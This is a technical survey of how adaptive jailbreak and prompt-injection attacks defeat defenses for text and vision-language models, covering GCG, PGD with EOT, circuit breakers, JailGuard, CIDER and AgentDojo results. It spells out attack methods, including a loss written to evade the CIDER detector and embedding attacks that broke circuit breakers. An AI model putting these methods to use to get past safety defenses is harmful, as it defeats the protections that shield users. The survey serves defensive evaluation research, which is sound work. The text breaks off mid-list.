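With everything else unchanged, this new loss roughly doubled the attack success rate (ASR) of a standard text attack on the safety-trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Against a Llama 3 model protected by circuit breakers, a training method meant to interrupt harmful answers, it raised ASR from 2% to 50%. Someone who had seen only the 2% result would have credited the defense for a low ASR that was due to the attack's weak original loss.

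All of these experiments used text, but the objective doesn't depend on that, and an attacker could use the same gradient to optimize an image's pixels. Published image tests still use the old loss. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 14% for an image patch optimized with full knowledge of the defense, compared with 12% for a patch made without that knowledge. The attack tried to make the model begin its response with one of ten agreeable openings, so the low success rate may be partly due to the loss.

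Optimizing a judge's score has its own drawback, since the attack may learn to raise the score without defeating the defense. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated attacker was supposed to make a model print a certain word. It found that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it. This scored well, but the researchers learned nothing from it about the defense.

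### Why a failed text attack says little

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but an attacker can only change text by replacing whole tokens (words or pieces of words). The gradient at the old token can be a poor guide to the effect of the new one. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. It tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats the process from there. Its original version takes 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials, to find one string of 20 tokens.

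In early 2023, before GCG existed, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested three language models with ARCA and GBDA, the two text attacks then considered strongest. Each attack could choose 30 tokens. Against Vicuna, the only one of the three models with safety training, the better attack produced a chosen toxic phrase at most 8% of the time. This could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

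To find out which, the researchers adapted the planted test of Zimmermann and colleagues. They used GPT-2, a small model without safety training, and looked for text that is almost always followed by the same token. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", it is likely to close the bracket instead. The researchers tried huge numbers of contexts to collect rare continuations like this one, each with a probability of about one in a million, so they knew every test had a solution. Then they tested whether the attacks could find one.

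ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The result on Vicuna was uninformative because attacks this weak would probably have failed whether or not the model was robust.

The same researchers then attacked VLMs through the image, using the same kind of loss. They started from random noise and ran PGD for up to 500 steps with no real limit on the change. The attack succeeded every time on all four models they tried: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4 is the most informative case because its developers built it around Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. An image takes up about as much room in its input as the 30 tokens of the text attacks, so the main difference was that pixels can change smoothly.

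The 100% figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers counted an answer as toxic if the chosen phrase appeared anywhere in it. In the text experiments, Vicuna once swore at the user and then said it was kidding. The image result therefore shows that an attacker could control the words the model produced, but not that the attacker could get competent help with a crime. The result also covers only small models from 2023.

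Carlini, Nasr and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would break safety-trained models too. GCG confirmed this within months, but attacks of this kind are still unreliable, and *Claudini* shows how much their results depend on tuning. On a task where the attack had to make the model Qwen-2.5-7B print random tokens, one of the best existing methods reached an average loss of 4.02 with its default settings and 2.45 after an automatic search for better ones. The best method designed by Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. If an attack with default settings fails against a new defense, that is therefore very little evidence that the defense is robust.

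A failed attack is somewhat stronger evidence that a defense works when the model accepts images, because images, unlike text, are continuous inputs. But the image defenses of the last decade had continuous inputs too, and gradient masking still fooled their developers.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) is the closest language-model equivalent to Tramèr and colleagues' earlier work breaking thirteen defenses, and Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini worked on both. In the 2025 paper, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to test whether the defenses worked, not how much effort it took to break them.

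They used four kinds of attack, choosing for each defense the ones they thought most likely to work:

- **Gradients.** They ran GCG, but against only one defense, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model without safety training wrote an attack, saw the response and a score, and tried again, five times per session. It had 32 sessions for each request, and its weights changed as it learned. The researchers also gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defense.
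- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising earlier attacks, eight at a time, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

Eight of the defenses were tested against the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles things like email and calendars while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. The table compares that attack with AgentDojo's own static attack, which uses a single fixed template. Utility is AgentDojo's measure of how well the agent does its ordinary work. The underlying model is Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row but the last, where the defense is itself a specially trained 70B model.

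| Defense | What it does | Static ASR | Search ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request at the end | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Guard | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Guard | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Guard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
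| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injected instructions | 5% | 96% | 73% |

The other four defenses did no better. Reinforcement learning had a 98% success rate against RPO, which adds an optimized safety prompt, and GCG had 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against circuit breakers and against StruQ, another training method. Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a test prompt to detect tampering, but the attack still got the model to do a task of the attacker's choosing with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

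Tests of the MELON defense give a rough idea of how much an attack gains from information about the defense. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without a description of MELON and 95% of the time with one.

The static attack scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini with every defense and also with no defense, so that test could not distinguish a good defense from a useless one. The search attack scored 75% with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 81% with Protect AI. Spotlighting and PIGuard may therefore have helped a little, but it's hard to be sure, because each figure comes from one search per scenario and the researchers say that results vary a lot between runs. They believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time, but they didn't show it.

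The GPT-5 Mini result is also relevant to Rando and colleagues' claim that there has been no progress. When the search succeeded against the undefended models, it typically needed 58 queries for GPT-5 Mini and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Requiring more queries is progress, though 58 won't stop a determined attacker.

As a group, people did better than the search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is slightly unfair, since hundreds of people took part and the program ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search beat the other two.

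The researchers left out one family of defenses, in which the agent sets its plan before reading any untrusted text. Planted instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so the attacks would have failed in most scenarios by design. But such an agent can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads.

All of this is indirect evidence about multimodal jailbreaks. None of the twelve defenses protects against images. The researchers tested ten of them on prompt injection, and only RPO and circuit breakers on jailbreaks. But an attacker who can send an image to a VLM can usually type as well, so the VLM's safety prompts, guards and safety training face the same text attacks, plus attacks through the pixels. The study provides much less evidence about defenses that only clean up the image.

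### Which checks carry over

Tests still need an attacker who knows the defense, and they still have to cover the whole system, including any guard. Developers should still publish their code, measure how much the defense worsens the system for ordinary users, and invite other people to break the defense. Scoring each request by its worst result across all attacks matters even more for jailbreaks, because attacks as different as an optimized image and a role-play prompt are less likely to succeed on the same requests.

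The threat model has to describe the attacker's access instead of a pixel budget, including whether they control the image, the text or both, how many attempts they get, and whether they see scores or only answers. The rule about the loss now has two parts. The attack's loss has to track the judge's verdicts, and those verdicts have to track harm. A simple way to check the first part is to read the answers with the lowest loss. If they start agreeably and then refuse, the attack needs a better loss.

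**Convergence.** Doubling the number of PGD steps is still a good way to test whether an attack that optimizes pixels has converged. For text and readable images, testers increase effort by adding queries, restarts and people's time. The search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, yet people broke every scenario where it had failed. A flat curve shows only that one method has stopped improving, so testers should plot ASR against queries for each kind of attack.

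**Budget sweeps** still make sense for optimized pixels, but the measured attack success rate (ASR) can fall as the budget grows, as it did for Qi and colleagues. A tester should therefore plot the loss alongside the ASR, because a worsening loss means that the attack is broken, which a falling ASR alone doesn't establish. Readable content has no $\varepsilon$, so the number of attempts is the natural thing to vary instead.

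An attack that can change an image without limit must succeed against a classifier, but a jailbreak may not exist. No input can make a model explain how to make a weapon if it hasn't learned how. So an attack success rate below 100% with no limit on pixel changes isn't proof that a jailbreak attack is faulty. The tester can instead check whether the attack can force a harmless sentence that the model is known to produce for some other input, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did with GPT-2. An attack on an open VLM that fails this check isn't ready to test a defense.

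One of the five warning signs of gradient masking is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one. This sign is also uninformative for text, because people and search programs routinely beat gradient attacks there without any masking. It is still useful for optimized pixels if both attacks have the same budget and goal.

Some tools for testing and building image defenses have no counterpart for jailbreaks yet. When any input is allowed, there is no limit on how far an attack may change the input, so there is no distance to check and no radius within which randomized smoothing could guarantee a safe answer to a typed request. Fixing the plan in advance protects some agents, but it doesn't help when the answer itself is the harm. There is also no accepted equivalent of AutoAttack, although Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) offer an automated black-box attack as a step toward one. Until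 one exists, a jailbreak test needs skilled people who know the defense and have time to try to break it, whereas image tests could mostly do without them.

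## Do defenses that clean, vary or re-encode the image hold up?

These defenses hold up only partly. Adversarially trained vision encoders have withstood serious attacks, but only ones that change each pixel slightly. Purification with diffusion models looked about as strong until researchers computed its gradients correctly. Researchers have mostly tested consistency checks against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. For all three, there is least evidence about the attacker who matters most for jailbreaks, someone who knows the defense and can submit any image.

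### Purification

Purification redraws the image before the model sees it, in the hope of keeping the content and losing the attack. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN did this in 2018 with older generative models. The best-known successor is DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It uses a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise a little at a time:

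1. Add random noise to the image, enough to drown out a small perturbation but not the main shapes.
2. Run the diffusion model from that point until the noise is gone.
3. Pass the result to the classifier or VLM.

In symbols, the first step turns an image $x$ into

$$x' = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. With too little noise, the perturbation survives. With too much, the diffusion model invents a different picture.

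The resemblance to the 2018 defenses suggests that an attacker needs a gradient through the long loop, averaged over the random noise with EOT. Nie and colleagues attacked their own defense through the loop using the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backward instead of storing every step. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71%, higher than that of adversarially trained networks at the time.

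Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that errors in the adjoint method's gradients had weakened that attack. They instead computed exact gradients through a loop with fewer denoising steps, averaged them over several draws of noise, and ran ordinary PGD. At the same budget, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 47%, below that of the adversarially trained networks it had seemed to beat.

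In *DiffBreak* (2025), Andre Kassis and colleagues found further gradient errors in the code people used for such tests. They also objected that earlier tests scored each attack image on a single purification. Purification adds new noise each time, so an attacker can resubmit an image that fails. An image that gets through one purification in ten has a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. Kassis and colleagues report that the defense collapses when tests allow repeated submissions. A majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness, but another of their attacks defeated the vote too.

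Retries are an even bigger problem with jailbreaks, since asking a chatbot again takes almost no effort. Perturbation size is also a problem, because DiffPure depends on the perturbation being fainter than the image's content, and a jailbreaker can make it just as strong.

The evidence on jailbreak images is mixed even without an adaptive attack. Qi and colleagues found that DiffPure neutralized their jailbreak images. In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) ran images from the same attack through a diffusion denoiser, and a significant number of harmful requests still succeeded. Replacing suspicious images with denoised ones hardly affected the VLMs' usefulness, but it protected them much less than refusing to answer did. The two groups' settings may explain the difference. If so, the right amount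 of noise for one attack is a poor guide to the right amount for another.

Cleaning the image also leaves the accompanying text unchanged. *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested BlueSuffix, which cleans both. On LLaVA-1.5, it cut FigStep's attack success rate from 36% to 6%, but jailbreaks that wrap the request in a text template still worked 65% of the time, compared with 69% on the undefended model.

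### Checking whether altered copies agree

A consistency check also alters the image, but uses the alteration to detect an attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, start from the observation that attack inputs tend to be fragile. If a slight change to the picture breaks the attack, the model's answer changes a lot, while the answer to an ordinary question stays roughly the same. For images, the method works like this:

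1. Make several altered copies, for example eight, by flipping, rotating, cropping, masking, blurring or recoloring the picture.
2. Put the user's question to the VLM once with each copy.
3. Turn each answer into a vector and compute the similarity $S_{i,j}$ of every pair. Divide each row of the resulting table by its sum, which gives a distribution $Q_i$ for each answer.
4. Measure how far apart these distributions are, and flag the input if any pair exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

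$$D_{i,j} = \sum_{k} Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)} \ \ge\ \theta$$

JailGuard also flags the input if every answer is a refusal.

If a model gives the same harmful answer to two of three copies of an input and refuses the third, and the refusal has a similarity of 0.2 to the other answers, the largest divergence is about 1.14. This is far above the threshold of 0.025 that JailGuard uses for images on MiniGPT-4. But if all three answers are harmful and have pairwise similarities of 0.95, the largest divergence is about 0.0009, and the input passes because the check only measures whether the answers agree.

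Fragility is a property of attack images that nobody built to be sturdy. Random resizing and padding relied on it as well, until EOT broke that defense. The equivalent attack on JailGuard would look for an image that works on average across the alterations $t$:

$$\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid t(x),\, q)\big],$$

where $q$ is the request and $y$ a harmful answer. The better this attack does, the more of the copies lead to the same kind of answer, and the lower the divergence. So the attacker doesn't even need a second objective for evading the detector.

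JailGuard's main result, 82.90% accuracy on image inputs, comes from a static attack set. Its developers checked that every attack worked on the unprotected model, which is good practice, but none of the attacks was designed to evade JailGuard. The developers also chose its settings using the same 15 kinds of attack that they tested on, and they warn that performance may drop on others. Performance also varies by model. When Xu and colleagues ran JailGuard on 800 pairs of a harmful request and an optimized image, it detected 94% of them with GPT-4V but only 32% with InstructBLIP, a VLM with weaker safety training.

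Xu and colleagues' own detector, CIDER, compares similarities instead of answers. They had noticed that optimized jailbreak images lie closer to harmful requests, in the vector space of the VLM's encoders, than ordinary photos do. Denoising moves them away again. CIDER therefore does the following:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the vectors of the request, $E_t$, and the image, $E(x)$.
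2. Denoise the image for 350 iterations and compute the similarity again after every 50.
3. Refuse to answer if the similarity has dropped by more than a threshold $\tau$ at any of these points, that is, if for some denoised version $d_k(x)$

$$\cos(E_t, E(x)) - \cos(E_t, E(d_k(x))) > \tau.$$

Otherwise the VLM answers from the original image as usual. The check adds about one second per input, whereas JailGuard takes eight to nine times as long as the VLM alone.

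This closely resembles feature squeezing, a 2017 detector that compared a classifier's predictions before and after a simple cleanup of the image. Warren He and colleagues broke it the same year by including the comparison in the attack's loss. For CIDER, the corresponding loss would be

$$L_{\text{jailbreak}}(x) + \lambda \max\Big(0,\ \max_k\big[\cos(E_t, E(x)) - \cos(E_t, E(d_k(x)))\big] - \tau\Big),$$

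with $\lambda$ setting the weight on evasion. The attacker can compute gradients through the encoders and the denoiser, or use BPDA for the denoiser. A jailbreaker also writes the request and can reword it to change $E_t$.

CIDER's developers did not try this. They tested CIDER on 160 harmful requests, each paired with five images from Qi and colleagues' attack. CIDER detected 79.7% of the 800 pairs, and the attack success rate fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. On images from another optimization attack, it detected 93.9%. These are good results against attacks that ignore the detector, but they are based on only a handful of reused images.

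The false alarm rate is also higher than it looks. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of clean images passed, but they had paired those images with harmful requests. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about images, scores fell by about 30%. Ordinary questions are usually about what is in the image, so denoising may well lower the similarity between the question and the image even without an attack.

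Comparing detectors at a fixed rate of false alarms avoids this problem. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, set the false alarm rate at 1%. At that rate, CIDER caught an average of 2.4% to 7.8% of attacks, depending on the VLM. It caught 12% to 41% of one of the six kinds of attack and less than 5% of each of the others. None of these attacks required knowledge of CIDER.

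A second test of CIDER at a fixed false-alarm rate gives an even lower figure, but the test had a bug and its result deserves no weight. In *Blind, Not Weak*, a study of safety classifiers and disguised requests, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed 5% false alarms and caught 1.0% of attacks, while flagging inputs at random would have caught 5%. They later found that their version of CIDER had compared vectors from the wrong space, and they haven't rerun the test since fixing it. They warn against treating the result as evidence about the published method. Their attacks were also text drawn in images, which contains no optimized noise for a denoiser to remove, and CIDER's developers had never claimed to stop such attacks.

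SmoothVLM, presented by Jiachen Sun and colleagues in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024), applies the idea to adversarial patches, where the attacker controls only part of the image. It makes copies of the image with randomly altered pixels and takes the majority response, much like randomized smoothing. The matching attack is again EOT, this time over the random pixel changes. Sun and colleagues report an ASR of at most 5% on two VLMs, and say that patches stayed sensitive to the random changes even under adaptive attacks. This is better evidence than CIDER has, but it comes only from the developers and covers only patches, while someone jailbreaking a chatbot controls the whole image.

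### Adversarially trained encoders

The third design changes the encoder. Christian Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained CLIP's vision encoder on adversarial images, a direct descendant of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Since a VLM's encoder has no single correct label, the training compares vectors instead. With $\phi_0$ the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one, it solves

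$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\right].$$

PGD searches for the small change that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output on the clean image, and training then reduces that distance. Developers can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the language model.

Adversarial training was the idea that survived in 2018, so the attack to try is a longer, better-tuned PGD through the whole VLM. Schlarmann and colleagues ran PGD for up to 10,000 steps, with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, to make LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choosing. They report that this kind of attack stopped working once they replaced the encoder with an adversarially trained one. The attack had white-box access, and the defense adds no randomness or extra loop that might mask the gradient.

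But as Qi and colleagues pointed out, a jailbreaker doesn't need to hide the change to the image. Training on changes of up to 4/255 gives no guarantee against attack images like theirs, where the limit is 64/255 or there is none.

This training gives even less assurance against a harmful instruction typed into the picture. The black letters in a FigStep image differ from a blank white page by 255 levels per pixel, while the encoder learned to ignore changes of two or four. A FigStep image also has no hidden perturbation, so $\delta$ is zero, and the objective trains the new encoder to produce the same vectors as the old one. The old encoder passed on the words, so a perfectly trained new one does too. Refusal depends on the language model, which this training does not change.

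Lu and colleagues found that FigStep had an ASR of 36% on LLaVA-1.5 with the ordinary encoder and 34% with the robust one. On Bunny, a smaller VLM, the ASR fell from 42% to 38%. On a third model, mPLUG-Owl2, it fell from 32% to 4%, which the argument above doesn't predict. Lu and colleagues had started the adversarial training from standard pretrained encoders for the first two models, but from the encoder inside the finished VLM for mPLUG-Owl2. mPLUG-Owl2's accuracy on ordinary questions dropped from 65.0% to 58.4%, somewhat more than for the other two models. Perhaps its encoder had become worse at reading text. Asking the model to read out harmless typed text would settle this.

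Lu and colleagues' own method, ProEAT (later E2AT), trains the parts after the encoder:

1. PGD perturbs an image within 8/255 to make a harmful answer more likely, and 20 iterations of the text attack GCG produce a suffix for the request.
2. The connector and the language model learn to refuse the combination.
3. The model also trains on ordinary conversations, and the method keeps adjusting the balance between the two goals.

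Training the language model to refuse can help against readable content in images. On LLaVA-1.5, ProEAT halved FigStep's attack success rate to 18%. On another set of attacks, which pair a request with a related image, it reduced the rate from 32% to zero.

Lu and colleagues also report a test with "adaptive" attacks, where the attacker knows the defense. Out of 100 attempts each, an attack on image and text together succeeded 2 times instead of 68, GCG 8 times instead of 98, and AutoDAN, another text attack, 8 times instead of 100. But they don't give a budget or number of steps, or say how they adapted the attacks. The training also included GCG, but with 20 iterations instead of the standard 500. A model trained to begin with a refusal may mainly have learned to resist attacks that aim for an agreeable beginning. An attack using Geisler and colleagues' loss, which scores whole answers,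 could test this.

### PDA, a defense tested against its own randomness

Some recent work does follow the advice to attack a randomized defense's average behavior. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) leaves the image unchanged and varies the question. A language model writes five paraphrases of the user's question and splits each into three simpler questions. The VLM answers all 15, and a vote over the paraphrases decides the final answer. The method adapts randomized smoothing to text, so the matching attack optimizes the image against many random paraphrases at once.

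They ran PGD with full access to LLaVA-1.5-7B, then three versions of EOT, which averaged over the paraphrases, the simpler questions, or both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ImageNet-D, a set of synthetic pictures of objects, and VQA-v2, a set of questions about photos.

| Attack | ImageNet-D, no defense | ImageNet-D, PDA | VQA-v2, no defense | VQA-v2, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
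| PGD, 2/255 | 25 | 57 | 45 | 75 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 17 | 54 | 39 | 72 |
| EOT, paraphrases | 20 | 53 | 41 | 72 |
| EOT, simpler questions | 23 | 55 | 40 | 70 |
| EOT, both | 21 | 54 | 42 | 74 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that PDA keeps a clear margin under adaptive attack, but the results without a defense give reason to doubt this. With the model's weights and a budget of 8/255, PGD should make an undefended VLM wrong nearly every time, yet the VLM still answered 39% of the VQA-v2 questions correctly. The EOT attacks also did better than PGD on the undefended model, which has no paraphrases to average over, so PGD had probably not converged. Averaging over both sources of randomness should be the best attack on PDA, but on VQA-v2 it was the weakest of the three attacks. Too few random samples could explain that, but the description of these tests gives neither the number of samples nor the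 number of PGD steps.

Another of their comparisons helps show how strong the attack was. Under PGD at 2/255, JPEG compression alone raised accuracy to 51% on ImageNet-D and 68% on VQA-v2. Random changes to the image raised it to 55% and 70%, close to PDA's 57% and 75%. Attackers have known how to get past both of these simpler defenses since 2018. Because JPEG compression did almost as well as PDA, this test can't show that PDA is the better defense.

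PDA also raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-D pictures, from 62.5% to 75.8%, so part of its gain isn't robustness. Asking several simple questions presumably helps with classification generally. The gain on GPT-5, from 67% to 76% on images made to fool LLaVA, may have the same cause. PDA also slows answering, which took 15.5 seconds per picture instead of 4.5 on a larger LLaVA.

PDA's tests measure wrong answers, not jailbreaks. The defense assumes that the question is benign and only the image is adversarial, so rephrasing the question helps recover what the user wanted. In a jailbreak, the user wants the harmful answer, and five paraphrases of a harmful request are still harmful.

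### Broken, survived or untested

Here "no serious adaptive test" refers to the developers' own evaluation. Someone else may have attacked the defense since.

| Defense | Most informative test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure on classifiers | White-box PGD with EOT at 8/255. Accuracy fell from about 71% to 47%, and further with retries | Broken by adaptive attacks |
| DiffPure on jailbreak images | Images made without regard to it | No serious adaptive test |
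| JailGuard | Static set of known attacks, 82.90% accuracy | Main result isn't adaptive |
| CIDER | Optimized images made without regard to it, 80–94% detected | No serious adaptive test |
| SmoothVLM | The developers' adaptive attacks, using patches | Survived, but only for patches and only its developers' attacks |
| Robust CLIP | White-box PGD through the VLM, up to 10,000 steps, at most 4/255 | Survived a serious attack, for small changes only |
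| ProEAT | Three attacks without stated budgets or steps, ASR of 2–8% | No serious adaptive test |
| PDA | White-box PGD up to 8/255, and EOT with an unstated number of samples | Survived an adaptive attack that was probably weak |

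## Do defenses built into the model's training or activations hold up?

Defenses built into a model's training or activations probably don't hold up against a determined attacker, although few people have attacked them through images. Circuit breakers, the best-known defense of this kind, failed completely against two attacks on text models. Image attacks on circuit breakers mostly failed, but nobody had designed those attacks to get past them. Newer defenses read or edit a VLM's activations, the internal values it computes while processing an input, but their developers have rarely tried hard to defeat them.

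### How circuit breakers work

Ordinary safety training, such as fine-tuning on the VLGuard dataset of images and questions, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still draw on it. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the harmful answer itself. When the model begins to produce one, its activations should be diverted so that the answer becomes incoherent.

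Their main method, representation rerouting, trains a copy of the model on two sets of text. One set contains harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, because a request might trigger a refusal before the harmful activations appear. The other set contains ordinary conversations and proper refusals. Write $r(x)$ for the original model's activations on a text $x$, and $r_{\text{cb}}(x)$ for the copy's. For a harmful text $x_s$ and an ordinary text $x_r$, the two losses are

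$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(r(x_s),\, r_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \|r(x_r) - r_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\|_2.$$

The rerouting loss $L_s$ is 1 if the copy's activations on a harmful answer point the same way as the original's, and 0 if they are at right angles. The retain loss $L_r$ keeps the copy's behavior on everything else unchanged. At step $t$ of $T$, training minimizes

$$\alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r,$$

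so it starts with rerouting alone and ends with equal weight on both.

Across ten text tests, nine of them attacks, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. Both models did about as well as before on general benchmarks. Over-refusal rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3.

### Attacks through the image

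Zou and colleagues also added circuit breakers to a VLM, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B. They attacked it with white-box PGD (budget 32/255, 1,000 steps) on 133 harmful requests with images and labeled the answers by hand. The protected model complied 84% less often than the original. Its scores on two benchmarks of ordinary image questions stayed within 0.5% of the original's.

The attack had full access to gradients, but it optimized the usual objective, the probability that the model's answer opens agreeably. Circuit breakers are designed for this case, since they let the model start and then disrupt what follows. In another of the tests, a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the agreeable opening into the model's answer and lets the model continue. This worked 95.0% of the time on the original Mistral and 4.9% of the time on the protected one. So even an image that guaranteed an agreeable opening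 would probably have achieved little.

The 84% reduction is therefore weak evidence about how well the defense handles images that lead to a harmful answer by another route. An adaptive attack could score whole answers, as Geisler and colleagues do. It could also favor images that keep the protected model's activations close to the original model's, since anyone can download the original. Nobody seems to have published an adaptive image attack on the protected LLaVA.

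The closest test used a different kind of VLM. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon-7B, which converts each image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much like words. This conversion is a form of rounding and blocks the gradient, so they trained a small network as a smooth approximation of it. They did not limit how much the image could change. When they optimized a separate image for each of 80 requests, about 70% of the images worked. After they added circuit breakers trained only on text and optimized new images against the protected model, at most 3.8% worked. A single image optimized for all requests worked on up to 10% of them, compared with 72.5% on the unprotected model.

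This is decent evidence that training on text carries over to images, but the attack had several weaknesses:

- The stand-in also ran on the forward pass when they measured these results, so they were testing a slightly different model. With Chameleon's real conversion, one type of image fell from 70.0% to zero and the other from 71.3% to 47.5%, even without circuit breakers.
- The attack was very sensitive to its settings. Aiming for "Sure" instead of a longer opening that mentioned the request cut success on the unprotected model from 70.0% to 18.8%. Settings that suit the unprotected model may not suit the protected one.
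- The text attack GCG did worse than images on the unprotected model (64%) but better on the protected one (10% against 3.8%). Perhaps circuit breakers really do work better against images, or perhaps the image search got stuck.

Judging was also difficult. The protected model often wrote gibberish, which the automatic judges sometimes labeled harmful, so Rando and colleagues did not count any answer with more than 15 special characters as a successful attack. This rule seems sensible, though it could discard a real success that contained code.

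### Attacks through text

The first serious break came within months. Zou and colleagues had included an embedding attack, which skips the words and optimizes the vectors that the language model receives in their place. It succeeded 15.7% of the time against the protected Mistral and 9.6% against the protected Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found this suspicious, because an attack on continuous inputs with no limit should nearly always succeed. They made three changes:

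1. They moved each value by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, as PGD does, because the original attack depended heavily on its learning rate.
2. They started from an ordinary instruction instead of a row of x's. Otherwise the model would write the target sentence and then go back to writing x's.
3. They generated an answer after every five steps, 20 in all for each request, and counted a success if any answer was harmful.

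The first two changes raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%, and the third raised both to 100%. Schwinn and Geisler didn't tune any of these changes. The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. The results therefore show that circuit breakers don't stop this attacker, but they don't show that circuit breakers make a model worse.

An embedding attack is similar to an image attack because a VLM's language model also receives an image as a sequence of vectors. But an image can produce only the vectors that the encoder and connector can output, so the 100% result shows that harmful input vectors exist without showing that any image can produce them.

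Later attacks used real text. Geisler and colleagues' main result against a protected Llama 3 was a 23% success rate, and they reached 50% on a subset of the requests. They noticed that the protected model often began to stutter late in its answers, so some of the successes may have limited use to an attacker. The reinforcement-learning attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* later broke circuit breakers on every request tested.

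| Attack | What the attacker changed | Model with circuit breakers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, PGD | Image, up to 32/255 | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 84% less compliance than without the defense |
| Rando and colleagues | Image, no limit | Chameleon-7B | ASR 0–10% |
| Schwinn and Geisler | Vectors in place of text | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | ASR 100% |
| Geisler and colleagues | Text | Llama 3 8B | ASR 23%, or 50% on a subset |
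| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Text | Text model | ASR 100% |

*The Attacker Moves Second* groups circuit breakers with defenses that train on a fixed set of attacks. It compares them to early adversarial training on images, which failed until researchers began optimizing new attacks at every training step. The grouping is a little unfair, since Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers rather than attacks, so that the defense wouldn't depend on the attack. But their training, like that of the other defenses in the group, did not search for inputs that defeat the model being trained.

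### HiddenDetect

A defense can also monitor the activations without changing them. Zou and colleagues also tried this with a small classifier that checks the activations at every word of the answer and stops the model if they look harmful. On Llama 3, the classifier cut the average attack success rate over five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, while rerouting cut it to 3.1%. They noted that the attackers in these tests didn't know about the classifier.

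Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, check the input before a VLM answers, and need no training. Their idea is that a model's middle layers may lean toward refusing even when the final answer doesn't. The method works like this:

1. Make a list of tokens typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". Build a vector $v$ with a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary.
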